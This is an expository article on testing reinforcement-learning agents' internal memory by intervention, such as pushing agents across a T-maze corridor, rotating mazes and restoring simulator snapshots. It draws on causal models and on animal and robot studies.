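# Testing the internal memory of reinforcement-learning agents by intervention

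## Internal memory and why watching an agent does not reveal it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions, and training shifts it toward the actions that earn reward. The surroundings might be a maze on a grid, a simulated building or, for a robot, a real room. A trained agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which is often partly random. An episode is one run of a task from start to end.

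In many tasks, an agent must act on information that it received early in the episode and that is no longer available. An agent that still acts correctly may hold the information in its internal memory, meaning its own changing state. It may instead have kept the information outside itself, for instance by staying close to the left wall of a corridor after passing a sign meaning "left". Watching the agent usually does not reveal which it did. Researchers therefore push the agent across the corridor mid-episode, or alter its memory directly, and see what it does next.

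### The loop between agent and world

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, reduce the exchange between agent and world to four rules. At time step $t$ the world is in a state $w_t$, which includes the agent's own position. That state gives rise to an observation $o_t$. The agent combines the observation with whatever it carried over from the step before, which yields a memory state $m_t$, and from $m_t$ it chooses an action $a_t$:

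$$w_t \sim P(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad o_t \sim P(o_t \mid w_t)$$

$$m_t \sim P(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid m_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means a random draw, and the bar means "given". In a simulator, the experimenter can fix all the random choices with a single number, the seed $\omega$. Each rule then becomes an ordinary function, such as $m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega)$, and the experimenter can rerun the same episode exactly.

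Under these rules, an event at step 1 can affect the action at step 20 by two routes. One stays inside the agent, from $m_1$ to $m_2$ and on through to $m_{20}$. The other runs through the world. The action $a_1$ changes $w_2$, some of that change survives until $w_{20}$, and it reaches the agent through $o_{20}$. Off-loading means relying on the route through the world. The agent's body is part of the world in this scheme. If a robot stands on the left side of a corridor because of something it passed earlier, its position holds information about the past in $w_t$, even if its controller has no memory.

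Whether the inside route exists depends on the neural network that chooses the actions. A purely feedforward network computes each action from the current observation and keeps nothing for the next step, so $m_{t-1}$ drops out of the third rule and $m_t$ is only an intermediate result. Such an agent is called reactive. A recurrent network feeds some of its internal values back in as inputs at the next step. In one common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), cells hold values from step to step, and learned "gates" control when each cell is written to, read and reset. These values make up the internal memory $m_t$ and hold information about the present episode, whereas the network's connection weights hold what the agent has learned over thousands of episodes and, in most designs, change only during training.

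This matters because the current observation $o_t$ often doesn't determine the right action. A task is partially observable when the same observation can come from different world states that call for different actions. Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, call this problem aliasing and illustrate it with a T-shaped maze. The maze is either blue, with the reward in one arm, or cyan, with the reward in the other. If the start is lit, the agent can use the colour to choose an arm. If the start is dark, the agent receives the same grey in both mazes, so no rule that maps the current observation to a turn can be right in both. Pezzulo and Nolfi distinguish two solutions, in which the agent either enriches its internal state, by remembering or inferring which maze it is in, or acts so that its later observations differ between the two mazes.

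### The road sign task

The standard test of memory in artificial agents is a T-maze with an early cue. The agent starts at the foot of the T and sees a cue that determines which turn is correct. It then travels along a corridor where the cue is out of view and must turn left or right at the junction.

The T-maze comes from psychology. Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024), in *Rodent maze studies*, trace its shape to a device Robert Yerkes made for earthworms and a box in which Walter Hunter tested rats soon afterwards. Edward Tolman then noticed that rats in a T-maze tend to alternate, going right if they last went left. Alternation requires some trace of the previous choice, and researchers still treat a drop in it as a possible sign of impaired short-term memory.

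Early animal experiments with a delay between cue and choice already showed why correct choices alone do not establish internal memory. *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (Hunter, 1913) compared rats, dogs, raccoons and young children, as *The problem of raccoon intelligence in behaviourist America* (Pettit, 2009) recounts. Hunter first taught each subject that a light meant food. He then confined it where it could watch three bulbs, lit one of them, put it out, and released the subject after a delay. The rats typically managed a delay of one second, the raccoons up to 25 seconds and the two dogs up to five minutes. By that measure, the dogs had by far the best memory of the animals. But the dogs and rats chose correctly only if they kept their bodies pointed at the bulb for the whole delay. The raccoons and children wandered about and still chose correctly, and 89% of the raccoons'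 correct reactions began from the wrong orientation. Hunter even leaned over the box and yelled at the raccoons to distract them. A dog that stays pointed at a bulb does not need to remember which bulb was lit, because it can follow its own posture, and a score of right and wrong choices would not have revealed this.

Robotics researchers took up the task in the 1990s. Some researchers in the field evolve controllers by mutating them and keeping the most successful. In the 2002 study *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme cite versions by Ulbricht (1996) and Jakobi (1997), and take the name "road sign problem" from Rylatt and Czarnecki. In Ziemke and Thieme's version, the cue is a light on one side of the corridor, and in the simplest maze the robot should turn toward that side.

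*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced the task to recurrent reinforcement learning. The maze is a grid in which the agent observes three digits: 011 or 110 at the start (depending on the goal's location), 101 throughout the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The reward was 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 cells and trained ten agents at each length. All ten LSTM agents succeeded at every length up to 50 cells, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. An older recurrent design worked only with much shorter corridors. The maze became a benchmark for long-term memory; *Recurrent policy gradients* (2010), for example, reports results on it.

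In Bakker's maze, success is itself good evidence of internal memory. The corridor is one cell wide and looks the same everywhere, so the agent cannot use its environment to record which sign it passed. A reactive agent receives 010 at the junction whichever sign it passed, so it can do no better than chance.

### How an agent without memory solves it

A policy with no memory can again solve the task if the corridor is wider. Suppose the corridor is several tiles across, and the agent sees one tile in each direction. The start has a patch of grass if the reward is on the left and a patch of sand if it is on the right. The policy can then work as follows.

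1. While the cue is in view, step left for grass and right for sand, until a wall comes into view.
2. With a wall in view on one side and open floor ahead, go forward and stay beside that wall.
3. Where the corridor ends, turn toward the side on which the wall was running, which the shape of the corner in view still gives away.

Each instruction uses only the current observation. The one bit of information passes from the floor tile to the agent's position, and every step along the wall renews it. Pezzulo and Nolfi describe robots that evolved essentially this solution, except that the robot's orientation carried some of the information along with its distance from the wall. Their robots faced two junctions in a row, and those with recurrent connections behaved much like those without.

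An agent that can remember therefore does not necessarily do so. Ziemke and Thieme give a clear example. Their network could change its own connection weights during an episode, but only when the activation of a "decision unit" reached 0.5. It had no other way to carry information from one step to the next. In the simplest maze, the evolved network never activated that unit. It reached the goal by following the left wall when the light had been on the left, and otherwise by turning right when it faced the far wall of the junction. Someone who saw only the robot and its success rate could easily have concluded that the network held a representation of the light, and Ziemke and Thieme warn against that inference.

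Déletang and colleagues deliberately set up this comparison, using grass and sand cues in a wide corridor. They tested an agent with an LSTM layer and a feedforward agent. Both reached the correct end with a probability of about 0.98 or higher for either cue, and both nearly always took the direct path along the cue's side. Only pushing them toward the opposite wall revealed a difference. More undisturbed episodes would not have helped, because the cue and the wall almost always agree in such runs, so a policy that follows a remembered cue and one that follows the wall make the same turn. The two policies differ when an agent has passed grass but is now beside the right-hand wall, which rarely happens without a push.

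An agent whose policy has some randomness will sometimes drift to the wrong side without being pushed, but these episodes are not a fair sample and can't replace the intervention. The agent may be beside the wrong wall because it misregistered the cue. Its memory and position are then both wrong, so a failure at the junction does not show which one it relied on. When the experimenter pushes the agent, its position no longer depends on how it registered the cue.

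### Why agents off-load, and when it fails

Agents can learn to off-load memory without being explicitly trained to, because the training signal in these experiments measures only whether they reach the goal. Pezzulo and Nolfi argue that such training keeps whatever simple and effective solution random variation produces, whether it relies on internal states or on well-chosen movement. Internal memory is often harder to learn, because the network has to discover that an observation from many steps earlier is relevant to the current reward. Bakker explains that the error signals needed to learn this tend to vanish or explode as they propagate back through time, a problem the LSTM was designed to address.

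People also use objects to reduce how much they have to remember, such as a folded page corner or a string around a finger. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such objects as "artifacts" and tests whether reinforcement-learning agents benefit from them without being instructed to. The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal and earned reward only for reaching it. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, the agent's own movements left a fading trail, and one size of agent did at least as well with it as a larger one did without. "Memory" in this work means the number of weights an agent needs to learn the task, not $m_t$, and the experimenters made most of the paths themselves. The fading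 trail most resembles wall-following, but the evidence for it is weaker because the effect was clear at only one size of agent and less so at another.

Off-loading can also be deliberate. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent's actions include setting and clearing bits that form part of its next observation, so a reactive policy can use them to store information. The designer then knows where the information is. Unplanned off-loading can mislead the designer into believing that the agent remembers something when the information is really in its distance from a wall.

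That belief matters once conditions change. Wall-following works as long as nothing disturbs the trace. A collision, a slipping wheel or an obstacle that forces a detour can put the agent beside the other wall, and a reactive agent will then follow that wall to the wrong end as smoothly as it would have gone to the correct end. Déletang and colleagues therefore regard off-loading as a flaw that can lead to fragile behaviour or even catastrophic failure. Pezzulo and Nolfi view it much more favourably, noting that people use diaries and reminders to good effect and that combining both strategies probably gives the best results. The two views are compatible, because position is a good place to store one bit in a corridor where nothing ever pushes the agent, and the danger comes from not knowing that the bit is stored there.

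### Three claims about an agent's memory

The statement "the agent remembers the cue" runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

The weakest claim, about dependence, is that the agent's behaviour depends in some way on its internal memory. In the notation above, a different $m_{t-1}$ would change the action probabilities even with the observation $o_t$ held fixed. A stronger claim, about content, is that the memory holds specific information, such as whether the agent passed grass or sand, which someone who could inspect $m_t$ could recover. A claim about use is that this content also guides the agent's choice, so that if "sand" replaced "grass" in the memory and nothing else changed, the agent would turn the other way.

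Use implies both dependence and content, but either of those can occur without the other. Suppose an agent chooses which way to turn based on the wall and uses its recurrent state only to count steps, so that it knows when to turn. It depends on internal memory, but that memory contains nothing about the cue. Now suppose the recurrent state accurately encodes the cue, simply because the cue was once an input, but the agent chooses its turn based on the wall alone, without using that content.

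Ziemke and Thieme's hardest maze is a real example. The robot passed two lights before the first junction, which makes four possible patterns, and this time the network did switch its weights, once per episode. Three of the four patterns led to the same new weights, and in three of the four the trigger was a wall in front of the robot, not a light. The robot needed the switch, so dependence holds, but the new weights suited the turns still to come, and Ziemke and Thieme wrote that these weights could hardly be said to represent the lights. A similar question had come up ninety years earlier with Hunter's raccoons. Hunter and Lawrence Cole, who had studied raccoons before him, agreed that something inside the animal bridged the delay, but Cole thought it was a mental image and Hunter thought it was something simpler, probably a muscular sensation.

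Sometimes the architecture settles the dependence claim before any experiment. If the policy is a feedforward network and its only input is the current observation, there is no $m_{t-1}$ for the action to depend on. If the agent succeeds on a delayed task, the environment must have carried the information it needed. The input still needs checking, because some designs feed the network a window of recent observations, which gives the agent a memory as long as the window. A recurrent layer makes internal memory possible but doesn't show that the agent uses it. Ziemke and Thieme's wall-follower had a mechanism for internal memory and never switched it on.

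## Choosing what to change and predicting what each explanation implies

To test whether an agent uses its internal memory, an experimenter must create a situation in which an agent that remembers the cue and an agent that follows the wall would turn in different directions. A small causal model of the task helps because it shows which variable to change and what should happen under each explanation.

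### The cue, the position and the choice

Déletang and colleagues describe their wide-corridor task with three variables. $F$ is the floor cue, grass ($g$) for a reward on the left or sand ($s$) for one on the right. $P$ is the side of the corridor the agent is on partway through the episode, and $T$ is the end of the maze it finally reaches. Both are either left ($l$) or right ($r$). With $\Pr$ for probability, to keep it apart from the position $P$, the model is

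$$\Pr(F,P,T)=\Pr(F)\,\Pr(P\mid F)\,\Pr(T\mid F,P)$$

As a diagram, this has arrows from $F$ to $P$, from $P$ to $T$, and directly from $F$ to $T$. In an agent that purely off-loads, the direct arrow from $F$ to $T$ is missing. Given the agent's position, the cue makes no further difference, so the last factor reduces to $\Pr(T\mid P)$. In an agent that relies wholly on internal memory, the position makes no difference, and the factor reduces to $\Pr(T\mid F)$. An agent can also have both arrows into $T$, for instance if it follows a wall when it sees one and its memory when it doesn't.

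The direct arrow covers every route from cue to choice that does not pass through $P$. These routes include internal memory, and also the agent's heading if $P$ records only which side the agent is on. The arrow is therefore evidence of internal memory only to the extent that the experimenter has included other traces of the cue in $P$ or ruled them out separately.

A numerical example shows how little ordinary episodes reveal about the factor $\Pr(T\mid F,P)$. Suppose a trained agent goes to the cue's side 99% of the time. Its success rate after grass is then

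$$\Pr(T=l\mid F=g)=0.99\,\Pr(T=l\mid F=g,P=l)+0.01\,\Pr(T=l\mid F=g,P=r)$$

Both probabilities on the right are 1 for an agent that remembers, while for a wall-follower they are 1 and 0. The overall success rates are 1.00 and 0.99, a difference that would be easy to miss. In 1,000 episodes, half of them with grass, an agent would be beside the right-hand wall after grass in only about five.

### Setting a position and merely observing it

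Even those five episodes can mislead if the agent sometimes misregisters the cue. Suppose it relies entirely on memory but gets 1% of cues wrong. After grass, it is beside the right-hand wall only when it registered sand, so it always turns right there. The observed value of $\Pr(T=l\mid F=g,P=r)$ is therefore 0, the same as for a wall-follower. If the experimenter instead moves the same agent to the right-hand wall after grass, whatever it registered, it turns left 99% of the time.

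The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation keeps these two quantities apart. A vertical bar alone means selecting the episodes in which something happened. The expression $do(P=r)$ means making it happen. More exactly, a causal model computes each variable from its causes and some chance element, and $do(P=r)$ deletes the rule for $P$, puts the constant $r$ in its place and leaves every other rule as it was. In a simulator, the experimenter overwrites the agent's location in the world state $w_t$, leaves its memory state alone and lets the episode run on. The quantity of interest is

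$$\Pr(T=l\mid do(P=r),\,F=g)$$

The cue $F$ needs no $do$, because the simulator already picks it at random.

In a separate experiment, Déletang and colleagues show how far the two quantities can differ. The task is another T-maze, with a floor entirely of grass or sand, in which the agent must collect a reward pill at one end. They trained agent A only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The experimenters then switched the pill's location at random without changing the floor. Agent B still went to a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536.

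The arithmetic behind the drop is short. With $R$ for the location of the pill and $F$ now for the type of floor, the two probabilities are

$$\Pr(T=l\mid R=l)=\sum_f \Pr(T=l\mid F=f,R=l)\,\Pr(F=f\mid R=l)$$

$$\Pr(T=l\mid do(R=l))=\sum_f \Pr(T=l\mid F=f,R=l)\,\Pr(F=f)$$

The two calculations differ only in the weight they give each floor. When the experimenter only watches, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so sand gets all the weight. When the experimenter places the pill, sand and grass each get half. Agent A goes left on one floor and right on the other wherever the pill is, so it goes left about half the time when the experimenter places the pill.

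The pill's position had little effect on agent A, which went left with probability 0.536 when the experimenters put the pill on the left and 0.527 when they put it on the right. When they set the floor instead, it determined the agent's choice in at least 98.7% of runs. Agent B showed the reverse pattern, with the floor having almost no effect on its choice. The pill and the floor are usually correlated in these mazes, as are the cue and the nearby wall in the corridor task.

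### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter should write down what each explanation predicts before pushing anything. After a grass cue, the probabilities of the correct left turn are roughly these:

| Change in mid-corridor | Agent remembers the cue | Agent follows the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Push to the right-hand wall | 1 | 0 |
| Push to the centre | 1 | Unclear, perhaps 0.5 |

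Pushing the agent to the opposite wall is the better test because it gives a wall-follower a definite but wrong cue. Pushing it to the centre only removes the cue, and the off-loading explanation doesn't predict how the agent's policy would respond to an observation with no wall in it.

A rough calculation shows how the choice of push affects the number of runs needed, assuming that an agent does what its explanation predicts 95% of the time. After a push to the opposite wall, a correct turn is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the agent remembers as if it follows the wall, so two correct turns in independent runs favour memory by 361 to 1. After a push to the centre, a wall-following agent would turn correctly half the time. A correct turn there favours memory by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 to 1, and it takes eight in a row to pass 100 to 1. A wrong turn after a push to the centre is more informative,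 at 10 to 1 against memory.

The figure of 0.5 also hides a trap. A wall-follower that has lost its wall might always drift left. After grass it would be right every time, and an experimenter who tested only grass would conclude that it remembered. Testing both cues at the same position avoids this:

$$\Delta(p)=\Pr(T=l\mid do(P=p),F=g)-\Pr(T=l\mid do(P=p),F=s)$$

Writers on causal inference call this a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the cue on the choice with position held fixed. It is close to 1 for an agent that relies on its memory. It is 0 for a pure off-loader at every position, even the centre, because an agent that always drifts left from there also does so after sand. Intermediate values suggest that the agent uses both memory and position, or that it remembers the cue only some of the time.

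Déletang and colleagues pushed their agents to the opposite wall, and the results were close to these predictions, near 1 for the LSTM agent and near 0 for the feedforward agent.

### When to push, and how far

The push must come after the cue has gone out of view, because a reactive agent that can still see the grass will step left again and look exactly like one that remembers. It must also come after the agent has taken up its position, since before that the agent has no trace to disturb. Finally, it must leave enough corridor for the agent to act on what it remembers. An agent pushed one step before the junction might fail because it has no room to recover. Déletang and colleagues waited three steps.

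Within those limits, the timing of the push still matters, because $P$ is the position at one moment and the test applies only to the memory at that moment. An agent might store the cue internally for a few steps, until it reaches the correct wall, and then stop storing it. The test would then correctly show memory if the push came early and off-loading if it came late. Pushing at different times in separate runs shows when the agent starts to depend on the wall.

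The push has to move the agent far enough to change what it observes. In a corridor five tiles wide, an agent that sees one tile in each direction sees the left-hand wall only from the leftmost column. It sees no wall from the three middle columns, so pushing it one tile from the leftmost column has the same effect on its view as pushing it three. It sees the right-hand wall only from the fifth column. An agent with a longer view might see both walls from every column and judge its side by which is nearer, in which case any push past the midpoint would be enough. A larger push is also more likely to leave the agent in a state it never encountered in training, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

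### Traces that a sideways push leaves in place

Pushing an agent from one wall to the other changes its position but not its heading, so an agent that stores the cue in its heading could recover from the push without any internal memory. The push would have been a poor test of Hunter's dogs, which kept their bodies pointed at the bulb, or of Pezzulo and Nolfi's robots, whose orientation carried part of the information. The experimenter should therefore turn the agent as well as move it. Doing each separately shows whether the agent relied on its position or its heading.

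Designers can sometimes block such a trace before training starts. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) includes a task in which a simulated robot lifts a cube, pauses, and drops it into one of four coloured bins. The program that produced the training demonstrations varied the starting, grasping and dropping poses but kept the pause pose fixed, which prevented information from leaking to the memoryless comparison policy. In the model, this removes the arrow from $F$ to $P$, so the pose contains no information about the cue.

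Another option is to move the agent to a random place. In a simplified water maze from *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015), the agent searches a circular tank for a platform it cannot see. After the agent has spent five steps on the platform, the simulator moves it to a random position and leaves the platform where it was, so the agent's new position carries no information about the platform's location. Recurrent agents returned to the platform faster than they had first found it. An agent without recurrence learned a limited search strategy but could not use what it had found. Because the resets were also part of training, off-loading memory onto the agent's position was never useful. The comparison therefore shows that recurrent agents could learn to remember the platform's location, but not whether they would have done so without the resets.

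The trace may not be spatial. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tests a robot policy with a memory on a task called BlinkCount, in which it has to respond to a light signal with the right number of presses, from one to five. In the demonstrations it learned from, higher counts came with longer signals. To separate count from duration, the experimenters fixed the signal at 50 steps for every count. The signal for five presses normally ended after 39 to 47 steps, closest to the new length. The robot succeeded in 5 of 9 episodes when five was correct and in 1 of 41 otherwise, and 36 of its failures came from pressing too many times. It had mostly remembered how long the signal lasted rather than the count.

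The experimenters also altered the time stamps in the robot's memory. Stretching all of them by half raised the number of episodes with too many presses from 15 to 38, as expected if the robot estimates the count from elapsed time. They also predicted that stretching only the stamps after the signal would make the robot stop early and that compressing them would cause extra presses. Instead, stretching caused extra presses and compressing had no effect. So the robot's memory is sensitive to time, but their account of how it uses time was at least partly wrong. The policy succeeded in only 48% of normal episodes, and a more competent one might not use elapsed time as a shortcut.

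### Moving what the agent has to remember

An experimenter can move the thing the agent is supposed to remember instead of moving the agent. The information available to the agent about the change then determines whether a correct action or an error is evidence of memory.

In TakeItBack, a robot task used in *μVLA* (2026), an object starts in a visible goal region and an outside disturbance then displaces it. The robot has to put it back, so success depends on using information about where the object was. If an object instead moves while the agent can't see it, memory predicts failure. An agent that goes to the old, empty spot is acting on memory, whereas one that goes straight to the new spot must be getting the location from somewhere else. Counting only successes would therefore credit the wrong agent with using memory.

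Tasks in which information goes out of date also test whether an agent can replace what it has stored. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) built two families of such tasks in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. In Color-Cubes, the agent moves around a grid of coloured cubes and must reach and interact with the cube of a target colour. At each step there is a set chance that a non-target cube teleports to another cell. The agent sees the layout only at the start and after each teleport. The target colour changes after each success, so a cube that was irrelevant may become the target. An agent that still relies on an old layout can arrive at an empty cell.

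The tasks come in three versions. Trivial has one cube, and the agent never has to update anything. Medium has several cubes, and each new layout gives both positions and colours, so the latest layout is always correct and the agent only has to replace the old one with it. In Extreme, the layouts after a teleport leave out the colours. The agent has to compare the new positions with the ones it remembers, work out which cube moved, and carry its colour over to the new cell.

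Every agent that Shchendrigin and colleagues tested scored zero on both Medium and Extreme, on a five-by-five grid with three cubes and a 30% chance of a teleport at each step. They suggest that the agents' memory mechanisms fail when simple forgetting isn't enough, but we can't distinguish that explanation from others when every agent scores zero. The LSTM agent scored only 52% on Trivial, where it had nothing to update, so the agents may have failed partly because they hadn't learned to act on the grid. They might also have needed more training. Counting visits to cells that a cube had recently left would have shown whether the agents were acting on old layouts or on no remembered layout at all.

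Their other task, the Endless T-Maze, is easier to interpret. It chains T-mazes together and gives a new left or right cue at the start of each corridor, replacing the previous one. After the first step, the agent observes only how far along the corridor it is, so, as in Bakker's maze, it can't store the cue outside its memory. An agent without memory should do about as well as random guessing, getting one junction right half the time and three in a row an eighth of the time. With corridors of a fixed length, the memoryless agent scored 50% on one junction, between 16% and 24% on three, and 0% on ten.

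The LSTM agent scored 98% or more in every setting where corridor lengths varied at random, up to ten corridors in a row. Fast and Forgetful Memory, in which stored traces decay on a schedule, matched or came close to the LSTM when all corridors were equally long. With random lengths it did well on a single corridor, but with three or more it reached 43% at best and usually scored close to zero. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's learned forget gate, which can clear the old cue when a new one arrives, whatever the interval. Comparisons with two other recurrent networks support this explanation. One without gates succeeded in only a few settings, and one with simpler gates did better but adapted less well than the LSTM to new corridor lengths. However, each agent in the random-length results had also trained on random lengths, so the low scores show that Fast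 and Forgetful Memory failed to learn the task, not how an agent that had already mastered it would respond to a change in timing.

### Rotating a maze to test for scent trails

The information may also be in marks on the surroundings, in which case the test is to change the marks. In the simplest case, an artificial one from *Learning Policies with External Memory*, a memoryless agent carries loads between two ends of a track and uses a single external bit to record which way to go. Flipping that bit when the agent is halfway along should make the agent turn round.

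In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a way to change a mouse's surroundings that comes close to flipping a bit in a simulated environment. Their labyrinth branches six times, through 63 T-shaped junctions, into 64 dead ends, one of which dispenses water. Thirsty mice learned the route after about ten rewards. They might have remembered it, or they might have followed the smell of urine or other secretions they had left on the way back from the water.

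The labyrinth is symmetrical, so the experimenters could rotate it by 180 degrees, then adjust a wall segment and the water port to keep the layout and the water's location the same. Any scent marks now led to the dead end directly opposite the water. A mouse that followed its own trail should go to that dead end, and a mouse that remembered the route should go to the water.

They did this with four mice, each of which had spent at least six hours with the maze. Three went to the water on their first trip after the rotation, before visiting the opposite dead end. The fourth went to the opposite dead end once and then to the water. The mice continued to visit the water about five times as often as the opposite end.

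After the rotation, however, visits to the opposite dead end rose from chance level by a factor of 1.8, and the rate of rewards fell to 0.7 of its earlier value. These changes lasted an hour or more. Some use of scent alongside memory would explain them, but so would mistakes at the first junction, because a mouse that remembers the turns but gets only the first one wrong ends up at the opposite dead end. A disturbed mouse may make more such mistakes even if it never followed a scent trail.

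Rosenberg and colleagues rotated only the floor for two of the mice, which moves marks on the floor but leaves any on the walls where they were. For the other two, they rotated the whole maze, which also moves small construction flaws, such as a drop of glue, that a mouse could use as landmarks. The strongest evidence against reliance on marks therefore comes from two animals. Rosenberg and colleagues limit their conclusion to experienced mice and allow that the animals may use scent earlier, while still learning the way. The experiment also tests memory of a route learned over hours, which is a longer-lasting kind of memory than an agent's memory of a cue from earlier in an episode.

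### Removing the trace before training

Martin and colleagues approach traces in the surroundings differently. They compare agents that learned with a trace to agents that learned without one.

They call an observation $o$ an artifact of another observation $o'$ if anyone who observes $o$ must have observed $o'$ earlier:

$$\Pr(O_{t'}=o'\mid O_t=o)=1\quad\text{for some } t'<t$$

Martin and colleagues give the example of a reader who folds the corner of a page. Anyone who finds the page folded must have seen it unfolded earlier. The wall in the corridor task does not quite meet this definition, because an agent occasionally ends up on the wrong side. Seeing the left-hand wall therefore makes an earlier grass cue very likely but not certain. Pushing the agent is a deliberate way to break this link. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find it too strict to require certainty,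 and they leave partial information to future work.

From the definition they prove that an artifact makes part of the past redundant. Let $H$ be a history of $m$ observations that includes both an artifact and the earlier observation it reveals, $k$ steps back, and let $H'$ be the same history with that earlier observation removed. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard identity splits the information that the history gives about the next observation:

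$$I(O_{t+1};H)=I(O_{t+1};H')+I(O_{t+1};O_{t-k}\mid H')$$

The last term is the information the removed observation adds when the rest of the history is already known. This term is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and determines the removed observation, so the shorter history of $m-1$ observations is as informative as the full one. The proof requires the artifact to determine both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred, which a folded page does not always do. The proof also covers only what the history contains, so experiments are needed to test whether an agent uses the redundancy.

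In Martin and colleagues' experiments, an agent externalises memory if it does as well with artifacts as an agent of the same design with more weights does without them. They trained agents from 30 random initialisations for each size and setting, after choosing the best learning rate in separate runs, and compared total rewards with a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the clearest case, agents with 16 weights per action and the shortest path drawn on the floor collected an average of 6,467 rewards. Without the path, agents with 64 weights collected 1,921, and agents with 16 collected 184. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action. The number of weights also determines how much these simple agents see, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels for 16 weights and 8 by 8 for 64, so the size of the patch may explain part of the difference.

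The evidence is weaker in other cases. Agents with 256 weights and a few geometric landmarks on the floor collected 7,657 rewards, significantly more than the 6,434 that agents with 400 weights collected without landmarks. But the 400-weight agents did unexpectedly badly. Without artifacts, agents with 256 weights averaged 6,842 and those with 576 averaged 7,784. The landmarks pass the test only against the 400-weight agents, and the same is true of the fading trail that agents left behind them. A stricter definition, which Martin and colleagues presented in a May 2026 talk, also requires every agent of the same or smaller size to do worse without the artifact. The landmarks and the trail meet that condition on average, but by less than one and a half standard errors.

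Comparing agents trained with and without the line on the floor shows how large an agent must be to learn the task in each case. It doesn't show how any particular agent trained with the line now finds the goal, because the agents trained without it may have learned a quite different method. To learn that, the experimenter would take one of the 16-weight agents after training, shift the line, and see whether the agent follows it away from the goal. An agent that gets lost when the line moves clearly relied on it, but the same 16-weight agent might have learned to manage without the line if it had never had one.

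## Running a displacement test: the floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues pushed two trained agents, one with a memory layer and one without, to the opposite wall. The task, which they call the floor-memory environment, is small enough for an experimenter to control every part of it.

### The maze and the two agents

The experiment uses the wide-corridor T-maze, in which grass at the start means the reward is on the left and sand means it is on the right. The two cues are equally likely. One sentence in the paper reverses this pairing, but the results match the version given here. Because the agent sees only one tile around its body, it loses sight of the cue after two steps up the corridor.

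Agent a has a layer of LSTM cells. Agent b is a convolutional network, a type of feedforward network suited to grids and images, so it is purely reactive.

Déletang and colleagues trained their agents with Impala, an algorithm that raises the probability of actions that led to reward. They varied the random seeds during training so that the agents experienced many different episodes. The trained networks output a probability for each action, so an agent can make different moves from the same tile in different runs, which is one reason a single push proves little.

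### The procedure

With the bookkeeping spelled out, the test goes as follows.

1. Choose a seed and start an episode. Record the cue $F$.
2. Let the agent act freely for three steps.
3. Save the state of the world, the agent's memory and the state of every random-number generator.
4. Toss a coin. On heads, move the agent across the corridor to the opposite wall and change nothing else. On tails, leave it where it is.
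5. Record which side $P$ the agent is now on, and whether a push put it there.
6. Compute a new observation from the agent's current position and let the agent continue until the episode ends. Record the end $T$ that it reached.
7. Start again with a new seed.

Déletang and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts for each case. After three steps the agent is near the end of the corridor, so it has to hold the cue in memory only briefly.

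The coin toss makes the pushed and unpushed runs alike, on average, in everything that happened before step 4. If the experimenter chose when to push, they might favour runs in which the agent was staying close to the wall, and those runs could differ from the rest in other ways.

Step 3 is needed only if an episode is used more than once. It lets the experimenter run both outcomes of the coin toss from the same moment, first without the push and then, after restoring the saved state, with it. The two branches share the cue, the path so far and the contents of memory. If the later random draws are also the same, any difference between the branches must come from the push. The experimenter can instead run many continuations from the saved state, with new random draws each time, to see how often the agent turns left from that one situation.

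### What the simulator has to restore

The procedure requires a simulator that can reset to the start of an episode, rewind to an earlier moment, branch into several continuations and accept a seed. Rewinding is the hard part, and there are two ways to do it.

One way to return to a point in an episode is to replay the episode from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents that use software tools, does this in a deterministic environment. Before changing anything, the program re-executes every recorded action and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue, repeating this five times. It also does five runs with the original action, because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try without any change. Replay can also restore a recurrent agent's memory, provided that the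 network processes all the earlier observations again.

The other way is to store a snapshot. For small Python environments, this can take a single line of code that copies the whole environment object, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) shows. It is less convenient for larger programs such as the survival game Crafter, where the state is spread over many linked objects and other characters hold direct references to the player. To export this state, *One Life to Learn* (2025) had to trace all these links and save the internal state of the random-number generator so that the restored game would produce the same chance events.

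*OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that returns to visited states and samples new continuations, shows what else a snapshot can miss. For simulated robots, its snapshots contain the joint positions and velocities, the simulation time, the random-number state, the number of steps elapsed and the running statistics used to rescale the robot's observations. If those statistics changed between save and restore, the robot would receive different inputs in the same position. After the program restores the positions, the physics engine recomputes the quantities that depend on them. An experimenter who then moves the robot has to repeat this step, or the robot may receive an observation from its old position.

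Agents for Atari games often receive the last four frames together, which is a problem for memory tests because the frames act as a short memory. Both *OPTS-TTPO* and the 2023 study save these frames along with the emulator. If agent b had received its last four views, they would still have included the starting tile when the push came after three steps. Agent b could then have recovered without any recurrent layer, and comparing it with agent a would have been useless.

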